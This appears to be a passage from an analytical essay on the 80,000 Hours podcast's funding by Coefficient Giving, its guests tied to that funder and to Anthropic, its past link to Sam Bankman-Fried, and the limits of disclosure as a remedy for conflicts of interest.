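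80,000 Hours could learn more by asking everyone it places whether they listened to the show before they applied, and what they would have done without it. The answers would have the same weaknesses as the surveys, but they would be about specific jobs and recent episodes.

For the podcast itself, the 2025 review lists interviews, listening hours and subscribers, but no career changes. A year later, De Santis listed evaluating the impact of episodes among important projects that "currently fall between the cracks".

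## Funding, guests and conflicts of interest

Coefficient Giving pays for most of 80,000 Hours' work, supplies some of the podcast's guests and funds organisations where listeners might find jobs. It also ran one of the two surveys that 80,000 Hours cites as evidence of the podcast's influence. These ties don't prove that anyone has changed an episode to please the funder, but they give listeners a reason to ask who pays and whether the hosts disclose it.

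### Where the money comes from

80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026, according to its *Our donors* page. Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given "over £20 million". The next largest donor, who is anonymous, had given between £1 million and £2 million.

Coefficient Giving's grant record lists 13 grants to 80,000 Hours from 2017 to 2025, totaling $39.4 million. About $10.6 million of that was for marketing. The table compares the grants up to 2024 with the yearly income in 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts*.

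| Year | Income ($ million) | Coefficient Giving's grants ($ million) | Grants as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.03 | 1.13 | 55% |
| 2018 | 1.63 | 0.51 | 31% |
| 2019 | 7.18 | 4.80 | 67% |
| 2020 | 5.21 | 3.46 | 66% |
| 2021 | 1.21 | None | 0% |
| 2022 | 4.72 | 4.25 | 90% |
| 2023 | 17.80 | 15.92 | 89% |
| 2024 | 12.74 | 6.60 | 52% |
| Total | 52.52 | 36.66 | 70% |

The total is more reliable than the yearly figures, because a grant can appear in one year's record and the next year's accounts.

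All other donors together gave about $2 million a year over this period, roughly a fifth of the $10.4 million budget for 2025. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding 80,000 Hours and nobody replaced it, 80,000 Hours would have to close most of its services, though not immediately. From 2017 to 2024, 80,000 Hours took in about $15.6 million more than it spent, enough for a year and a half at the 2025 budget.

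80,000 Hours put AI at the top of its list of pressing problems in 2016, a year before Coefficient Giving's first grant, so the funding can't be why it first took that view. But the funding could make the view harder to give up. Coefficient Giving lists all 13 of its grants to 80,000 Hours under global catastrophic risks. If 80,000 Hours decided that global health was more pressing, it would probably have to persuade a different part of Coefficient Giving or find new donors.

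80,000 Hours says it has never accepted a company's donation in exchange for promotion. It is fairly open about its donors, but a few of the larger ones are anonymous, so listeners can't tell whether those donors have an interest in a guest's work.

### The funder's staff as guests

The 80,000 Hours archive lists guests by name without their employers. At least 13 guests worked for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) when they were interviewed, including Alexander Berger, Nick Beckstead, Lewis Bollard, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. The 13 account for at least 18 of the 259 numbered interviews, or about 7%. These counts exclude former staff and people whose organisations the funder supports, such as Geoffrey Irving.

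Holden Karnofsky has appeared most often, with five interviews, four of them before he left the funder. 80,000 Hours titled the first, in 2018, "The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring", praising the funder and advertising its jobs. The funder had begun funding 80,000 Hours in 2017.

Two interviews in 2026 also served partly to recruit people for the funder's plans. Max Nadeau talked about the founders Coefficient Giving wanted for Project Tailwind, and Luke Muehlhauser talked about institutions he thought someone should build. Coefficient Giving was also advertising Project Tailwind directly, as a search for people to take on "critical, unsolved AI safety problems that no one owns". The interviews were useful to anyone thinking of founding an organisation, because both guests know what the largest funder in the field will pay for. But a grantmaker's list of gaps also reflects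 its own beliefs, and neither guest was a neutral judge of that list.

In its summaries of the Muehlhauser and Nadeau interviews, 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving as the guests' employer but doesn't mention that it is also the show's largest funder. Readers have to go to the fuller notes or the recording for that. Many people read only the summary, and the tie matters in these episodes because the funder had something to gain from them.

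### Karnofsky's stake in Anthropic

The hosts have been more careful to disclose Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Wiblin and Harris (2023) disclosed the marriage in their introduction to *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, and said that Open Philanthropy was their largest supporter. A transcript on Podchaser shows that Wiblin also mentioned the ties on air before his first question. Karnofsky was then on leave from Open Philanthropy.

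Later in that interview, Karnofsky reminded listeners whom he was married to, "so take that for what it's worth", before explaining how a successful and careful AI company might help. It could spend its profits on safety research, influence regulation and train people who would become important in the field. He also said such a company could do a lot of harm by leaving everyone less time to understand the technology, and that he wasn't telling people to start one.

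By October 2025 he worked at Anthropic himself. In its introduction, 80,000 Hours noted his family's large financial stake in the company and said this made it impossible for people to see him as independent wherever he worked. Wiblin asked him whether Anthropic was doing enough, whether anyone could trust it, what might make it stop developing AGI, and whether it spoke up enough for strong regulation. Wiblin also asked whether the stake had biased him.

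That last question came 3 hours and 43 minutes into the interview, and the two discussed it for about four and a half minutes. Karnofsky's case for working at Anthropic had begun three hours earlier. Going by Wiblin's figures, about a third of first-hour listeners have probably left by that point in a long episode, so many would have heard the case and missed the question. When 80,000 Hours re-released the interview in November 2026, it repeated the disclosure in the notes and put "Anthropic" in the title.

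### Sam Bankman-Fried

The show's most damaging tie was to Sam Bankman-Fried. Wiblin interviewed him in April 2022, when he was a billionaire running the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the best-known example of earning to give. MacAskill had suggested that path to him when he was a student. According to 80,000 Hours, Bankman-Fried donated between £100,000 and £400,000 to it before 2017. His trading firm, Alameda Research, gave another £50,000 to £100,000 in 2018 and 2019. Together, these donations make up at most about 1% of the money the organisation has received.

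The interview was about taking a high-risk approach to crypto and to doing good. Bankman-Fried argued that donors should take bigger risks than people who want money for themselves, because a second billion dollars hardly changes a billionaire's life but can help almost as many people as the first.

The trouble with this reasoning shows up when someone follows it repeatedly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a donor bets everything on a 55% chance of doubling the money, and does so ten times:

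average result = (0.55 × 2)¹⁰ = about 2.6 times the starting sum

chance of having anything left = 0.55¹⁰ = about 0.25%

The average looks good only because of one outcome in 400. The calculation also assumes that only the donor can lose. FTX collapsed that November with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

80,000 Hours published a statement about him and still links to it from his entry on the donor list. It says that when it revised its career guide in 2023, it gave more space to avoiding harm and used him as a cautionary tale in the discussion of earning to give. It kept the interview in its archive.

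The collapse disrupted 80,000 Hours as well. Its chief executive, Howie Lempel, left to run the British arm of its parent, Effective Ventures, and it had no permanent replacement until January 2024. The organisation found this period hard because interim leaders couldn't easily make ambitious long-term plans. It then separated from Effective Ventures, partly to gain financial and reputational independence. The separation did not reduce its reliance on its main funder, which had supplied about nine-tenths of its income in 2022 and 2023.

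The interview style may have been a bigger weakness than the incomplete disclosure of Bankman-Fried's donations. Wiblin treats guests as collaborators and usually objects only once, which works badly when a guest is hiding something. Fuller disclosure wouldn't have exposed the fraud, which Bankman-Fried's investors had also missed.

### The charge of a closed circle

Critics fear that the funder, the advisers, the guests and the employers all belong to one circle. For example, Coefficient Giving funds both the show and Irving's research centre, Resolution, which was hiring when his episode came out. If a listener gets a job there, the funder might survey that person about what led them into the field, and 80,000 Hours could cite the answer when it next asks for money. Each of these steps is reasonable, but none requires anyone to convince a person outside the circle.

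In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, who had been active in effective altruism, and Luke Kemp published a critique of research on existential risk. Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that senior scholars had privately worried that people who criticised the movement's central figures would lose their funding, and she named Open Philanthropy as one of the funders. Jeremie Harris, the chief executive of the security firm Gladstone AI, makes a similar complaint from outside the movement, saying that Open Philanthropy's grantees got used to telling it what it wanted to hear. In the November 2026 essay mentioned earlier, Williams was more concerned about the movement's closeness to AI companies.

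People also move between the funder and the companies. Joe Carlsmith, a past guest of the show, moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, as Karnofsky had, and explained his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

The main danger of a closed circle is that its members might all be wrong about the same thing. In a hypothetical group of five advisers who each have a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is about 0.2% (0.3⁵) if they reached their views independently, but 30% if they all got their view from the same source. So when guest after guest agrees that AI is the most pressing problem, it matters how many of them reached that view separately.

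The field is small, so if the show refused to interview anyone with a tie to Coefficient Giving, it would lose many of the people who know the most, such as Muehlhauser, who has worked on AI risk since 2011. People who already agree also tend to find each other, so Coefficient Giving may support 80,000 Hours because the two think alike, rather than the funding having led them to agree.

That is a good defence of inviting the funder's staff, and 7% of interviews isn't an alarming share. It is a much weaker defence of the narrow range of views that listeners complained about, because plenty of well-informed people outside the field think its priorities are wrong.

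### What disclosure can fix

Disclosure helps most when listeners can check a claim. If a guest with shares in a company says that its safety method works, listeners can look for independent tests. They can't do that with Karnofsky's claim that AI development would slow only slightly without people like him. They know he has a motive to believe it, but not how much to discount it.

It also doesn't help people notice their own bias. In the comments on Carlsmith's post, someone at Anthropic said they had argued internally for things that would cost the company money, and had never noticed their financial interest affecting this. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that you don't have one. Similarly, a host could feel free to criticise a funder without noticing that the funding had kept a particular question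 from occurring to them.

Disclosure also can't show listeners which critics the podcast didn't invite, because a sentence in the introduction covers only the guest who appears.

Formal rules might help with conflicts of interest if they covered the choice of guests. The Charity Commission's *Governance 80,000 HOURS FOUNDATION* lists a policy on conflicting interests and another on trustees' conflicts. But these policies belong to the charity that takes the donations, not the body that runs the podcast, and their titles don't show what a host should do when interviewing a funder.

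### Criticism that reached the feed

The clearest case of the show airing criticism of its funder, Open Philanthropy, came on 5 November 2026, when it republished an interview with Jeremie Harris from the NonZero podcast. Harris had co-written a 2024 action plan on AI risk for the US State Department. He claimed Open Philanthropy had discouraged outsiders from briefing Washington because it feared officials would hear "powerful weapon" and start a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. He also said the funder had overestimated how long advanced AI would take to arrive, and that all this had made the field slow to engage with government. He still credited Open Philanthropy with understanding the problem better than almost anyone.

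Wiblin picked the episode and recorded an introduction. In its notes, 80,000 Hours identifies Coefficient Giving as its largest funder and warns that "not everyone will remember the history the way he [Harris] does". The caveat is fair because Harris was describing private conversations from years ago and was involved in the events himself. The show wasn't paid to run the episode and could easily have left it out.

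It was also a fairly easy way to publish criticism, because somebody else had done the interview, the complaint was mostly about the past, and nobody from the funder answered it. Muehlhauser, who runs the funder's AI governance grantmaking, would have been well placed to reply. His own interview came out that same autumn, but its summary doesn't mention the subject.

The hosts have been much tougher on AI companies, including those that employ their guests. Besides his monologue on the three companies' scandals, Wiblin suggested that Congress make their staff testify under oath and answer questions such as which safety results had been too embarrassing to publish. Karnofsky's employer was one of his targets. Such criticism could make it harder to get guests from these companies, so it is better evidence of independence from them than any disclosure. But the companies don't pay for the show,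 so criticizing them doesn't demonstrate independence from its funders.

The show has also let guests criticize its advice. In 2024 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI from outside effective altruism, told Wiblin that the 80,000 Hours guidelines on working at AI companies were "very wrong". The team included that exchange in the written highlights of 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, where people who skipped the interview would see it. An equally direct exchange with someone from Coefficient Giving about what Jeremie Harris alleged would be a harder test of the show's openness to criticism.
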